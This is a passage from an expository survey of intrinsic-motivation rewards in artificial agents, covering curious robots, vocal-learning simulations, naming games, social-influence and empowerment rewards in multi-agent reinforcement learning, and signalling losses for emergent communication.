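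The example also shows why each region needs its own list of errors. With a single list, a robot that moved from the radio to the ear would receive a reward of 0.45 without having learned anything, because its error would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. Averaging over only a few errors can also produce false progress. Three lucky predictions at the radio, with errors of 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46, would count as progress of 0.05. Averaging over 26 errors reduces this false progress, but the robot takes longer to detect real progress.

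### From biting to vocalising

Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a typical run. At first the robot moved at random and rarely faced an object. It then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, biting in every direction for a while and later vocalising in every direction. It didn't match the movement to the object, so it might try to bite the adult or bark at the elephant ear. Next it bit the ear and hit the hanging toy, often successfully. After that it began to focus on vocalising towards the adult and listening to the replies. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain that this started late because a bite either works or doesn't, whereas the pitch and length of a reply vary continuously and take longer to predict.

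Oudeyer and Kaplan repeated the experiment several times, and in most runs the robot moved from mismatched actions to well-matched ones and then to vocal exchange. No two runs were identical, and they had not yet gathered statistics on how much the runs varied. They offer the robot as a metaphor for thinking about child development, not as a model of it.

One objection is that the set-up already included a communication channel, since the only effect a sound could have was a reply from the adult. Oudeyer and Kaplan concede this but answer that the robot was not given this information and treated sound as one more motor output and the adult as one more object. They add that it is easier to explain how evolution could produce a general motive to learn than a special motive to communicate. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but the robot's achievement was modest. The adult's replies only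 echoed what the robot had just done and carried no information about the toys or anything else on the mat. Oudeyer and Kaplan call the result a primitive form of vocal interaction rather than linguistic communication.

The result also depends on the adult robot already responding predictably. If the second robot had also been untrained, its sounds would at first have been about as predictable as the radio. Neither robot would have made much progress by attending to the other, so the reward would probably have led both back to the toys.

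### A simulated vocal tract and a surrounding speaker

The AIBO could produce any pitch and length by setting two numbers. In *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2014), the learner had a harder problem, which infants also face. It had to learn which movements make which sounds, using a computer model of the human vocal tract. Each vocalisation lasted 0.8 seconds and consisted of two successive commands. Each command set nine numbers: seven for the shape of the tract, including the jaw and tongue, one for air pressure and one for voicing. The learner perceived the result at two moments, each time as three numbers. One measured how much sound there was, and the other two were the lowest formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

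This learner's reward came from progress in control instead of prediction. It picked a target sound, tried to produce it and scored the attempt as

$$c = e^{-d},$$

where *d* is the distance between the target and the result. A perfect attempt scores 1, and an attempt at distance 1 scores 0.37. The learner then favoured targets in whatever part of the sound space its scores had been rising.

Moulin-Frier and colleagues first ran nine simulations of 240,000 vocalisations each, with no other speaker. They sorted the results into silence, unarticulated sounds (silent at one of the two moments) and articulated sounds (audible at both). In the run they analyse most closely, 45% of about the first 30,000 vocalisations were silent and most of the others were unarticulated. From then until about vocalisation 150,000, the most common type was a sound followed by silence, at 62%. After that, 68% of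 vocalisations had full voice at both moments. Seven of the nine runs began with a mixture of silence and unarticulated sounds, and in seven the second stage was mainly unarticulated. Articulated sounds dominated the second stage in two runs and the third stage in four.

The explanation is the same as for the AIBO. All silent vocalisations sound alike, so there is almost nothing to learn about controlling them. An unarticulated sound can vary in three of the six perceived numbers and an articulated one in all six, so articulated sounds need more practice before the scores start to rise. The order roughly matches the order in which infants' sounds develop, but some of it was built in, because the simulated tract was silent in its resting position. Moulin-Frier and colleagues also placed the boundaries between stages by eye. They report no matching runs with randomly chosen targets, so it is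 hard to say how much of the order came from the reward and how much from the difficulty of the sounds.

In a second set of simulations, the learner could also hear an adult, represented by two fixed speech sounds. For each attempt it could set its own target or imitate one of the adult's sounds, and it favoured whichever had been bringing more progress. For roughly the first 450 updates of its internal model, imitation brought no progress because the adult's sounds were too far from anything the learner could produce, so it mostly practised alone. Then it began to improve at imitation and imitated more. Once it could reproduce the adult's sounds well, its interest in imitation fell again. Moulin-Frier and colleagues tried three different adults. The learner's early sounds were much the same with each, but its later sounds shifted towards those of the adult it had heard.

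The programmers had not specified when the learner should switch from practising to imitating, which is the strongest point in favour of the model. The model also makes a prediction that researchers could test, which is that infants would start to imitate earlier if the sounds around them were simple ones, such as growls, instead of syllables. But this adult was even less of a partner than the one on the play mat. It never responded to the learner, and the learner could imitate its sounds directly, without having to adjust for a much smaller vocal tract as a child does.

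### Balancing challenge against skill

Agents in a population that has to invent its own words have no adult to supply targets. If they try to name everything at once, they produce a confusing mix of rival words, so it would help if they could control how much they take on. The AI researcher Luc Steels proposed a method taken from the psychology of enjoyment. In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels recounts how the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers and surgeons who were absorbed in difficult activities for their own sake. Csikszentmihalyi called such activities autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". People enjoy them when the challenge matches their skill, but become anxious when it is too great and bored when it is too small. Because practice improves skill, they have to keep raising the challenge.

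Steels turned this into a rule for artificial agents, the autotelic principle. Cornudella and Poibeau (2015), in *Language Emergence in a Population of Artificial Agents*, applied it to ten agents that described scenes to one another, each containing two objects. At the first level of challenge, an agent names only the kind of object, such as a chair or a box. Higher levels add properties such as colour and shape, and the fourth also allows relations such as "left of". Each agent has a confidence score for its level, which starts at 0 and can reach 1. A good exchange raises the score by at most 0.008, and a bad one lowers it by as much as 0.032. If every exchange changed the score by one of these maximum amounts, confidence would grow only in agents that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and going from 0 to 1 would take at least 125 successes. When confidence and performance stop changing,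 the agent moves up a level if both are high (boredom) and down a level if both are low (anxiety).

The agents had full confidence in the first level after about 2,000 exchanges, in the first three after 5,500 and in all four by 9,000. Their success rate dipped when some moved on to harder descriptions before the others. Cornudella and Poibeau did not compare these agents with a group that faced all four levels from the start, so the experiment shows that agents can manage the difficulty themselves but not that this saves time.

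Like a learner driven by learning progress, an agent following the autotelic principle would reject the ear and the radio in the earlier example, because biting the ear would be boring and predicting the radio would cause anxiety. The learner driven by learning progress would then switch to another activity, while Steels's agent would make the same activity harder or easier, on a scale set in advance by the designer. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic" more broadly, for reinforcement learners that set their own goals, a definition that also covers the vocal learner.

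### How a naming game works

Researchers have studied active choice most thoroughly in the naming game, a simulation in which a population agrees on words for a fixed set of meanings. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker chooses a meaning as the topic.
3. The speaker says a word that it has for this meaning, or adopts a new word if it has none.
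4. The hearer guesses the meaning, if it knows the word.
5. The speaker indicates what it meant, and both agents update their vocabularies.

Agents update their vocabularies by a fixed rule. In the version used in *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (Schueller, Loreto and Oudeyer, 2018), a hearer that guesses wrong adds the speaker's word for that meaning to its vocabulary. After a correct guess, both agents delete every other word they have for the meaning and every other meaning they have for the word. Suppose the hearer calls an apple *tiga* and the speaker calls it *bolu*. The round fails, and the hearer now has two words for apples. If a third agent later says *bolu* to this hearer and the hearer guesses correctly, it deletes *tiga*.

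The population has reached agreement when every agent has the same single word for each meaning. In the standard game, the speaker picks its topic at random, so agents across the population coin words for the same things at the same time. The number of words each agent must remember rises well above the number it will finally need, then slowly falls.

### Choosing what to talk about

Schueller and Oudeyer (2015), in *Active Learning Strategies and Active Control of Complexity Growth in Naming Games*, let speakers decide whether to introduce a new meaning or repeat one they already had a word for. They compared strategies in populations of 20 agents with 20 meanings and 20 words. The most reliable strategy was to introduce a new meaning only when past exchanges about the known ones had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

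The measure of agreement was how much of a complete vocabulary the average pair of agents shared, in bits. Choosing one of the 20! possible complete vocabularies takes log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits. The first shared word adds 4.3 bits because it could have been any of 20 words, and the last adds 0 bits because only one word is left.

When agents using the 90% strategy had reached full agreement, agents choosing topics at random still shared little. A simpler strategy, which introduced a new meaning whenever the speaker's last exchange had succeeded, did only slightly better than random choice. In another, agents introduced new meanings until they knew about half of all meanings, then only repeated those they knew. This was as fast as the 90% strategy at first, but the population usually got stuck with an incomplete vocabulary. A 100% threshold was too cautious and had the same effect, because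 a single failure permanently stopped an agent from introducing new meanings.

The size of the advantage depends on the update rule. In the main comparison, Schueller and Oudeyer used a stricter rule than the one above. Agents adopted the speaker's word after every round and immediately deleted any conflicting one, so they could never hold two words for the same thing. When the stricter rule was relaxed, random choice became much faster and the 90% strategy hardly changed. The 90% strategy was still ahead, but part of its original lead came from the stricter rule slowing random choice.

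A follow-up, *Scaling the impact of active topic choice in the Naming Game* (Schueller and Oudeyer, 2016), counted the competing words directly. It used the looser rule, let the hearer choose the topic, and varied the population from 5 to 40 agents, with as many meanings and words as agents. Active choice reduced both the time to agreement and the largest number of word–meaning pairs an agent had to store, and it helped more in larger populations. The strategy that needed the least memory introduced a new meaning only after every known one had succeeded a certain number of times, and otherwise chose the meaning with the fewest successes. Agents using it never had to store more pairs than a finished vocabulary contains.

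These strategies are rules of thumb that need a well-chosen threshold. In a 2018 study, Schueller and colleagues replaced them with a reward close to learning progress. Each agent estimates how likely its exchanges are to succeed by comparing its own vocabulary with the words and meanings it has recently met. For example, an agent that says *bolu* for apple expects to succeed if it remembers two exchanges about apples and both used *bolu*. If only one did, it estimates its chance of success at a half. After each round, the topic's reward is the increase in the agent's estimated chance of success across all meanings, and the agent favours topics that have brought the most reward lately. A meaning that everyone already agrees on, like the ear in the earlier example, brings no reward. The agent adds a new meaning only when it expects to succeed with every meaning it knows.

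With 40 agents, 40 meanings and 40 words, this method reached agreement four times as fast as random choice, and the agents' vocabularies stayed below 40 pairs until the end. An agent spoke only about 15 times on each meaning before the whole population agreed. Remembering only the last two exchanges for each word or meaning worked best, and longer memories slowed agreement. *Active Control of Complexity Growth in Language Games*, a thesis on the same model, reports that active choice can come close to a calculated lower limit on the time to agreement. It also describes an online experiment in which human players did not choose their topics at random, though this doesn't show whether they were following learning progress.

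### A hearer that always adopts the word

In all these games, the update rule makes the agents agree, and curiosity or the choice of topic only affects how fast. Schueller and Oudeyer prove that under the strict rule, the population is certain to reach agreement eventually even if topics are chosen at random. A hearer adopts the speaker's word because its program requires it to, whether or not the word has ever been useful, so these games have no counterpart to the listener that always opens box 1. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer make the related criticism that naming games rarely address why agents should communicate.

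The fifth step of each round helps even more, because the speaker shows the hearer what it meant. The two agents therefore already have a reliable way to refer to things and only need to attach words to it. In the box game, by contrast, a listener that opens the wrong box learns only that the prize is somewhere else.

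## Rewarding agents for influencing one another

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Natasha Jaques, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded some or all of their agents for changing what the others did. Unlike the hearers in naming games, these agents could ignore one another. They also competed for the same food, so a speaker could have reasons to mislead as well as to inform.

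### Two games about apples

In both games, five agents share a map and each sees only the part around it. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks. It can also fire a beam, losing 1 point each time and taking 50 points from any agent the beam hits.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard some distance from a river. None appear until an agent starts cleaning the river, and they grow more slowly as it gets dirtier. An agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning, so others can eat the apples its work produces. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers.

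Selfish agents fail at both games because each learns only from the apples it collects itself. Suppose that an agent that stops to clean collects 2 fewer apples but adds 5 to the orchard, which the five agents share equally. The cleaner ends up 1 apple worse off, although the group as a whole is 3 better off. Selfish agents therefore learn to leave the cleaning to others, and in Harvest they learn to take the next apple before someone else does. All of them end up worse off, since even an agent that others exploit gets more reward in a cooperative group than in one where most agents are selfish.

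Information is also valuable in these games. An agent at the river can't see whether apples have appeared in the orchard, so it doesn't know when to stop cleaning and go there.

### Paying for a change in someone else's plans

Suppose agent *k* does or says something and agent *j* then acts. The reward compares *j*'s action probabilities, given what *k* actually did, with what they would have been on average if *k* had chosen among its alternatives. That average is

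$$p(a_j \mid s_j) = \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j),$$

where $\tilde a_k$ runs over everything *k* could have done and $s_j$ is what *j* sees and remembers. The influence reward is the KL divergence between the two distributions, summed over the other agents:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\big).$$

Holding $s_j$ fixed distinguishes influence from coincidence. If agents *j* and *k* both turn left because they see the same apple, *j* would have turned left whatever *k* did, so *k* gets no influence reward.

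As an example, let *k* send one of two symbols, each half the time. After the first symbol, *j* goes to the orchard with probability 0.9 and stays at the river with probability 0.1. After the second symbol, the probabilities are reversed. On average *j* is equally likely to go or stay, so the first symbol moves its probabilities from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 and earns

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

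A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.37 nats is 0.53 bits. The reward for the second symbol is the same.

The reward also depends on how often *k* uses each symbol. If *k* sends the first symbol 90% of the time, *j*'s average probability of going to the orchard rises to 0.82. *k* now earns only 0.025 nats for sending the usual symbol, because *j*'s response to it is close to *j*'s average behavior, and 1.24 nats for sending the rare one. *k*'s average reward per message is about 0.15 nats.

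This weighted average is the mutual information between the two agents' choices. To see why, start from the definition and write the joint probability as $p(a_k \mid s_j)\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)$. The factor $p(a_k \mid s_j)$ then cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

$$I(A_k; A_j \mid s_j) = \sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid s_j) \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \ln \frac{p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)}{p(a_j \mid s_j)}.$$

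The inner sum is the reward for one action, and the outer sum averages it over *k*'s actions. An agent's average reward over many steps is therefore the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately so that the agent can learn which of its actions had the effect. They caution that whether training maximises the mutual information depends on how the learning goes. The other measures they tried of the difference between distributions worked about as well as the KL divergence.

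They first tested the reward in a small game where one agent was trapped in a box and the other could either open the box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Agents with only the apple reward never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of rounds. This helped the trapped agent, but *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents earn the influence reward for affecting others, whether or not anyone benefits. An agent could also earn it by shutting a free agent in a box, because that would change what the other agent does.

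### A code made of movements

The simplest version of the method has no message channel. Some agents earn the influence reward and move first, and the rest see those moves before choosing their own. The training program computes the reward from the other agents' action probabilities, which it reads directly from their networks. Jaques and colleagues compared groups trained this way with ordinary selfish agents and with agents that could see one another's actions but earned nothing for influence. They ran the best settings for each method with five random seeds. Seeing others' actions helped, and the influence reward raised the group's total score significantly further in both games.

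A recording of Cleanup shows one way this happened. Only one agent, coloured purple, earned the influence reward. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but the purple agent moved only to fetch one. When it set off towards an apple that a nearby yellow agent couldn't see, its movement indicated that the apple was there, and the yellow agent changed its plans. At another moment, an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet because the purple agent did not head for the orchard.

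Moving and standing still had become a two-symbol code, which Jaques and colleagues compare to the waggle dance of bees. The code worked because the purple agent had stopped moving aimlessly. If it had wandered like the others, its movements would have carried little information about apples, and the yellow agent would have had little reason to react. The purple agent also gave up very little by signalling accurately, since going to an apple was worthwhile anyway.

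However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer. In the best settings for Cleanup, the agents being influenced also received the influence reward, so they had an incentive to respond. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's actions may influence others in uncooperative ways. Blocking a path or firing the beam could change another agent's behaviour without giving it useful information.

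### Influence through messages

In the next experiment, every agent sent one symbol per step, and all the others received it on the following step. The best settings used 9 symbols in Cleanup and 7 in Harvest. Each agent's network had one output for movements, which learned only from the reward for apples, and another for symbols, which learned from the influence reward. In the comparison group, the symbol output learned only from the reward for apples. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and scored significantly higher for most of training in both games.

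In Cleanup, the symbol output worked best with no apple reward. This may be because a speaker that isn't rewarded for apples gains nothing by misleading its rivals. But the best setting in Harvest kept the apple reward at full weight, so removing it doesn't always help.

Jaques and colleagues took some of their inspiration from children, who quickly learn to influence their partners by communicating during joint activities. They cite Melis and Semmann (2010), who report that researchers have interpreted this as evidence that children can form shared goals. But the influence reward contains no shared goal. It is closer to the pleasure a baby may take in getting a response to its sounds than to the wish to share attention.

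To find out what the messages had come to mean, Jaques and colleagues measured speaker consistency, which is how reliably an agent's symbols match its own actions. For one agent it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname*{avg}_{m}\left(1-\frac{H(a\mid m)}{H_{\max}}\right)+\operatorname*{avg}_{a}\left(1-\frac{H(m\mid a)}{H_{\max}}\right)\right],$$

where *m* is a symbol, *a* an action and $H_{\max}$ the largest entropy possible. An agent that always sends one symbol when cleaning and another when picking apples scores 1, and an agent that sends symbols at random scores 0. If the two activities are equally common and the agent sends the matching symbol 90% of the time, it scores 0.53.

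Speakers with the influence reward were more consistent than those without it. Lowe and colleagues had found that symbols and actions can match simply because one network produces both. That can't fully explain the difference here, because the comparison agents had the same kind of network. But consistency measures only positive signalling.

To see how listeners responded to messages, Jaques and colleagues measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's next action. It was almost zero for agents without the influence reward. For agents with the reward it was high, but only at steps where influence was at or above its average, and influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps. They conclude that listeners pay attention selectively, when a message is useful to them.

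That reading is plausible, but the same numbers could arise in other ways. In the earlier example, where *k* sends its usual symbol 90% of the time, influence is above average in exactly 10% of steps even though *j* always treats each symbol the same way. Mutual information is also high at influential moments partly by definition, because those are the moments when a symbol changed the listener's probabilities. And since the measure covers only two consecutive steps, it would miss any message that takes several symbols to send.

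### Whether a free listener heeds only useful messages

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem of uncooperative influence. A listener can ignore a message, and its movements are rewarded only for collecting apples. It should therefore change its plans only when a message helps it get apples, so a speaker could gain influence only by being informative.

This argument works in the version of the box game where box 1 holds the prize 40% of the time. A listener that obeys random symbols wins 25% of its games, while one that always opens box 1 wins 40%. Training will therefore teach the listener to ignore the symbols, and the speaker will lose its influence.

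With equal odds, both listeners do equally well, so the obedient one has no reason to stop obeying, and the random speaker can keep earning the maximum influence reward of 2 bits. A listener therefore drops useless messages only if following them lowers its reward. In Cleanup, an agent waiting for apples may have several equally good places to stand, and a symbol could move it from one to another without helping it. The argument also requires the listener to have a task, so it doesn't apply when agents influence each other without one, a case covered in a later section.

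The opposite problem is a listener that ignores every message. Garrido-Merchán points out that messages then have zero influence, so the speaker has no incentive to choose one over another. Babbling is still an equilibrium after the reward is added, because the reward can only strengthen a response that the listener already has, however slight.

Jaques and colleagues limit their argument to agents that interact repeatedly. A speaker that sends unreliable messages will then lose influence as its listeners learn to disregard them. In a single encounter, the listener can't learn from experience with that speaker, and a false message might work as well as a true one. Even with repeated encounters, an unreliable speaker loses influence slowly. The agents discount later rewards by 1% per step, so losing influence 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% as much as losing it now. A speaker is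 therefore unlikely to learn to be truthful to protect its future influence, and false messages will probably keep earning a reward until the listeners have adapted.

The main evidence for the argument is that, across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to collect more apples. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, both with p < 0.001. This fits the idea that the messages helped their listeners, and it counts against the idea that speakers mostly misled them. But an agent near the orchard might both collect more apples and have more chances to react to messages about them. Some settings could also have made agents better at everything, including responding to messages. A more direct test would have been to replace the messages with random ones during play and see whether the listeners' scores fell.

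### Influence without access to other agents' networks

In the earlier experiments, the training program needed access to *j*'s network to calculate *k*'s reward. In the last experiment, each agent instead learned to predict the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the map. It then used these predictions to estimate how the others would have acted if it had done something else. Because these estimates are poor for agents out of sight, an agent earned the reward only for influencing agents it could see. This restriction may also have encouraged the agents to stay close together.

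Learning to predict others might improve an agent's behaviour even without a reward for influence, so Jaques and colleagues trained a comparison group that made the same predictions but received no influence reward. This group did better than the ordinary selfish agents, and the agents with the influence reward did better still. However, this experiment measured influence through actions and had no message channel. Jaques and colleagues did not test whether agents could learn to use messages when the influence reward was computed from the agents' own predictions.

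Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's. It requires agents to see one another's rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| influence through actions, with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

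All three versions beat the selfish agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Agents that influenced others through messages scored lower than agents that did so through actions alone. The experiments differed in too many ways to show that sending messages did harm, but nothing in the scores suggests that messages added anything to what agents could already communicate by moving. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) reports that in Cleanup, inequity aversion reached a score of about 250 within 160 million steps, while the influence reward reached 200 after 300 million.

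Agents can earn a high total score without cooperating. In Harvest, the group can score very well if one agent never learns to pick apples, because the others then have less competition. Jaques and colleagues discarded the runs where this happened. They also recalculated the results with a penalty for unequal scores, and the influence agents still scored higher.

### Retests in the same games

Later tests of the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest found much smaller benefits. The public version of the games, which Jaques helped develop, is little help in checking the original scores. Its documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, lists A3C, the algorithm that Jaques and colleagues used, as untested. It gives results only for PPO, another common learning algorithm, with untuned settings.

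In the Utrecht University master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tested intrinsic rewards for curiosity and for empowerment in both games. Using untuned PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the results. PPO didn't succeed in Harvest at all, so this finding may be due more to the algorithm and its settings than to the rewards.

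Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, searching for good settings for every method. They trained groups of five agents and rewarded each agent for influencing any other it could see. In Cleanup, these groups did only marginally better than selfish agents, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward for prediction error. In the best groups, agents could see one another's rewards and had been given varying degrees of altruism. In Harvest, the influence reward made no substantial difference.

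However, Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most one million steps, compared with hundreds of millions in the original experiments, because they wanted to find out which methods work with little experience. Their result shows that the influence reward does not produce cooperation quickly, but not whether the original gains would appear after much longer training. They also did not test influence through messages, since their agents had no communication channel.

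### Rewarding possible influence instead of actual influence

The influence reward can also discourage a good strategy. Mutual information between two agents' choices can't exceed the entropy of either agent's choices, so an agent that always takes the same action gets no influence reward, even when that action is the best one. In the earlier example, *k* gets no influence reward if it always sends the same symbol, although *j* would still respond if *k* sent the other one.

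To avoid this, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, reward the influence that an agent could have. They call the version for pairs of agents transfer empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s) = \max_{\omega} I(A_k; A_j \mid s).$$

Here ω is a hypothetical policy for *k*. The program uses ω to calculate the reward, but *k* need not follow it. In the example, ω uses both symbols equally often, so transfer empowerment stays at 0.37 nats whatever *k* actually sends.

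The difference matters especially for a speaker with a perfect code. If the calculation fixes the whole situation, including which box holds the prize, such a speaker would always send the same symbol in that situation, so its actual influence is zero, while its possible influence is 2 bits. Jaques and colleagues' formula is less vulnerable to this problem because it fixes only what the listener sees and remembers, and the listener doesn't know where the prize is.

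Van der Heiden and colleagues tested both rewards in a task where a speaker guides a moving listener to one of several landmarks. The easier version had three landmarks and three symbols. The harder version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles that the listener couldn't see. They also trained agents with two standard algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG. In DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations, while MADDPG uses all the agents' observations during training.

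| Method | Target reached, easier task | Target reached, harder task | Obstacles hit, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 32.0% | 30.1% | 60.8% |
| MADDPG | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

Transfer empowerment clearly helped in the harder task, where naming a landmark was not enough and the speaker had to steer the listener. The influence reward did worse than MADDPG in both tasks, but this comparison is not quite fair, because the agents with the influence reward learned separately, whereas transfer empowerment and MADDPG used information from all the agents. The influence reward was far better than DDPG at getting the listener to the target in the easier task and about equal in the harder one.

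A follow-up by the same team, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022), compared MADDPG with the two rewards in three versions of the task, averaging the learning curves over three training runs. Agents with the influence reward ended up farthest from the target in all three versions. In the hardest one, their average distance was 1.08, compared with 0.52 for MADDPG and 0.44 for transfer empowerment. They also hit the fewest obstacles, in 22% of cases, perhaps because a listener that stays away from the target meets fewer of them. In the easiest version, MADDPG alone did best, so transfer empowerment can also hurt performance.

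The follow-up also examined what the symbols meant by sending trained listeners the same symbol for several steps. With MADDPG, the symbols corresponded fairly well to directions of movement. With transfer empowerment, the speaker had almost perfect control over the listener, and one symbol made the listener wait, which the MADDPG listener never did. Part of this improvement probably comes from directly adjusting the listener's network to make it more responsive. Eccles and colleagues also train the listener to respond, and found no gain from the original influence reward in their own test, which the next section describes.

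### Influence that improves the outcome

Strong mutual influence can also keep agents in a suboptimal arrangement. Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, found that agents cooperated more in a social dilemma when training increased the mutual information between their actions. But *PMIC* (2022) reports that methods maximising such correlations indiscriminately are more likely to settle on a suboptimal joint behaviour. Once two agents respond reliably to each other, switching to a better arrangement makes their responses less reliable for a while, which lowers their reward for influence. *PMIC* therefore records good and bad rounds separately, so that training can strengthen correlations found in the good rounds and weaken those found in the bad.

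More recent methods account for whether the influence was useful. *MAGIC* (2026) notes that strong influence can be harmful and that useful influence may take several steps to have its effect. It therefore looks at how an agent's action changes its teammates' later situations and uses the expected benefit to the task to decide which effects to reward. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines an agent's influence on another's action with the value of that action to the team. If a message makes a teammate more likely to do something harmful, the sender still receives the original reward, whereas the reward in *CARGO* is meant to discourage such messages.

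These corrections tie the reward more closely to the task, which removes some of its original appeal. Jaques and colleagues wanted agents to learn without seeing one another's rewards, but an agent can't weight its influence by the team's gain without knowing that gain. In *PIMAEX*, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) instead combine influence with curiosity to encourage groups of agents to explore.

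Simply encouraging influential messages still has some support. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) presents CORAL, a system in which messages based on a pretrained model of the environment help an agent adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Its training includes an auxiliary loss that favours messages with a causal effect on the agent's behaviour. Without this loss, agents needed almost twice as many interactions to match the full system and ended with clearly worse results in the most random environments. CORAL's other losses already trained the messages to help predict the environment, so the influence loss was applied to messages that carried information about it.

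## Training speakers to signal and listeners to listen

An influence reward strengthens a listener's existing response to messages, so it can't do much when the listener ignores them all. Eccles and colleagues tried to create that response by training speakers to make their messages depend on what they had seen, and listeners to make their actions depend on the messages. Both objectives grew out of work by Lowe and colleagues on how to tell whether agents are communicating.

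### Informative messages that nobody needed

Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures of communication researchers were using and found that most tested only the speaker. For example, researchers would list the messages that went with each observation, or calculate how well an agent's messages predicted its own next action. Only one measure, instantaneous coordination, was explicitly meant to measure listening. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated over many games.

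Instantaneous coordination can fail to detect listening. Suppose a speaker always announces truthfully whether it will play move 1 or move 2, and the listener always makes the best reply. In half the games the best reply is the same move, and in the other half it is the opposite move. The listener uses every announcement, but after either one it plays each move half the time, so the measured information is zero. Jaques and colleagues used this measure in the apple games and found that it was almost zero for agents without the influence reward. Some of those agents may have been listening in ways that depended on the situation.

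Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring the causal influence of communication instead. The tester holds one game fixed, including everything else the listener sees, swaps in each possible message in turn, and records how the listener's action probabilities change. Since only the message differs, it must cause any change. Jaques and colleagues developed a variant of this measure at about the same time and used it as their reward.

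Lowe and colleagues applied the measure to the payoff-table games, where messages had come to predict the sender's next move, and found that swapping the message hardly changed the receiver's behaviour. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the causal influence was within 2% of the score for a message with no effect. The average reward in the smallest games was 1.43, against 1.42 when the receivers got random messages. Yet the agents showed the usual signs of communicating, and a plot of one agent's policy showed it clearly announcing its next move. Even when the researchers left the message output untrained, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own move was 0.171, compared with 0.202 for trained messages.

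The receivers had little reason to listen. Both agents could see the payoff tables, and when Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the opponent's move, leaving out the message hardly reduced the networks' accuracy. In the box game, by contrast, the listener needs information that only the speaker has, so the payoff-table result provides little evidence about how hard it is to learn a useful code. But a researcher who looked only at the messages in the payoff-table game would have wrongly reported that the agents were communicating.

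Cutting the channel after training is not a reliable test either. A network can fail because its input looks unfamiliar, even if it never got any information from the messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one group with a channel and another without, and comparing their rewards. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cautions that the channel also gives the network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents exchange nothing useful.

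### A loss for the speaker

Eccles and colleagues introduced auxiliary losses for speaking and listening. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as a joint effort in which the speaker tries to be informative and relevant, and the listener assumes the speaker is cooperating.

An informative speaker sends different messages in different situations, so the obvious objective is the mutual information between the message and everything the speaker has seen and done. This equals the overall entropy of the messages minus their average entropy in a given situation. To maximize this, the speaker should use all its messages about equally often but always send the same message in the same situation.

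Eccles and colleagues found that training directly on mutual information gave poor results, and they suggest two reasons. One is that the slope of the entropy becomes infinite as a policy approaches certainty, so the training steps become erratic just where the objective is best satisfied. The other is that a speaker can't easily revise its code. To change its symbol for box 2 from 1 to 3, it has to pass through a policy in which no symbol has a probability above one half, and such a policy has an entropy of at least 1 bit. An objective that penalises all entropy in a given situation therefore discourages this change, and the speaker may be stuck with whatever code it formed first.

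Their solution was to aim for a moderate amount of randomness in each situation. If *m* is the message and *x* is the speaker's history, the signalling loss is

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda\,H(m) + \big(H(m\mid x)-H_{\text{target}}\big)^2 ,$$

where λ is a weight and training tries to make the loss as small as possible. The target is typically about half the maximum entropy, which is 1 bit for four symbols. In the box game with equal odds, a target of 1 bit and λ = 1 give these values:

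| Speaker | Entropy overall | Entropy for a given box | Mutual information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always sends symbol 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
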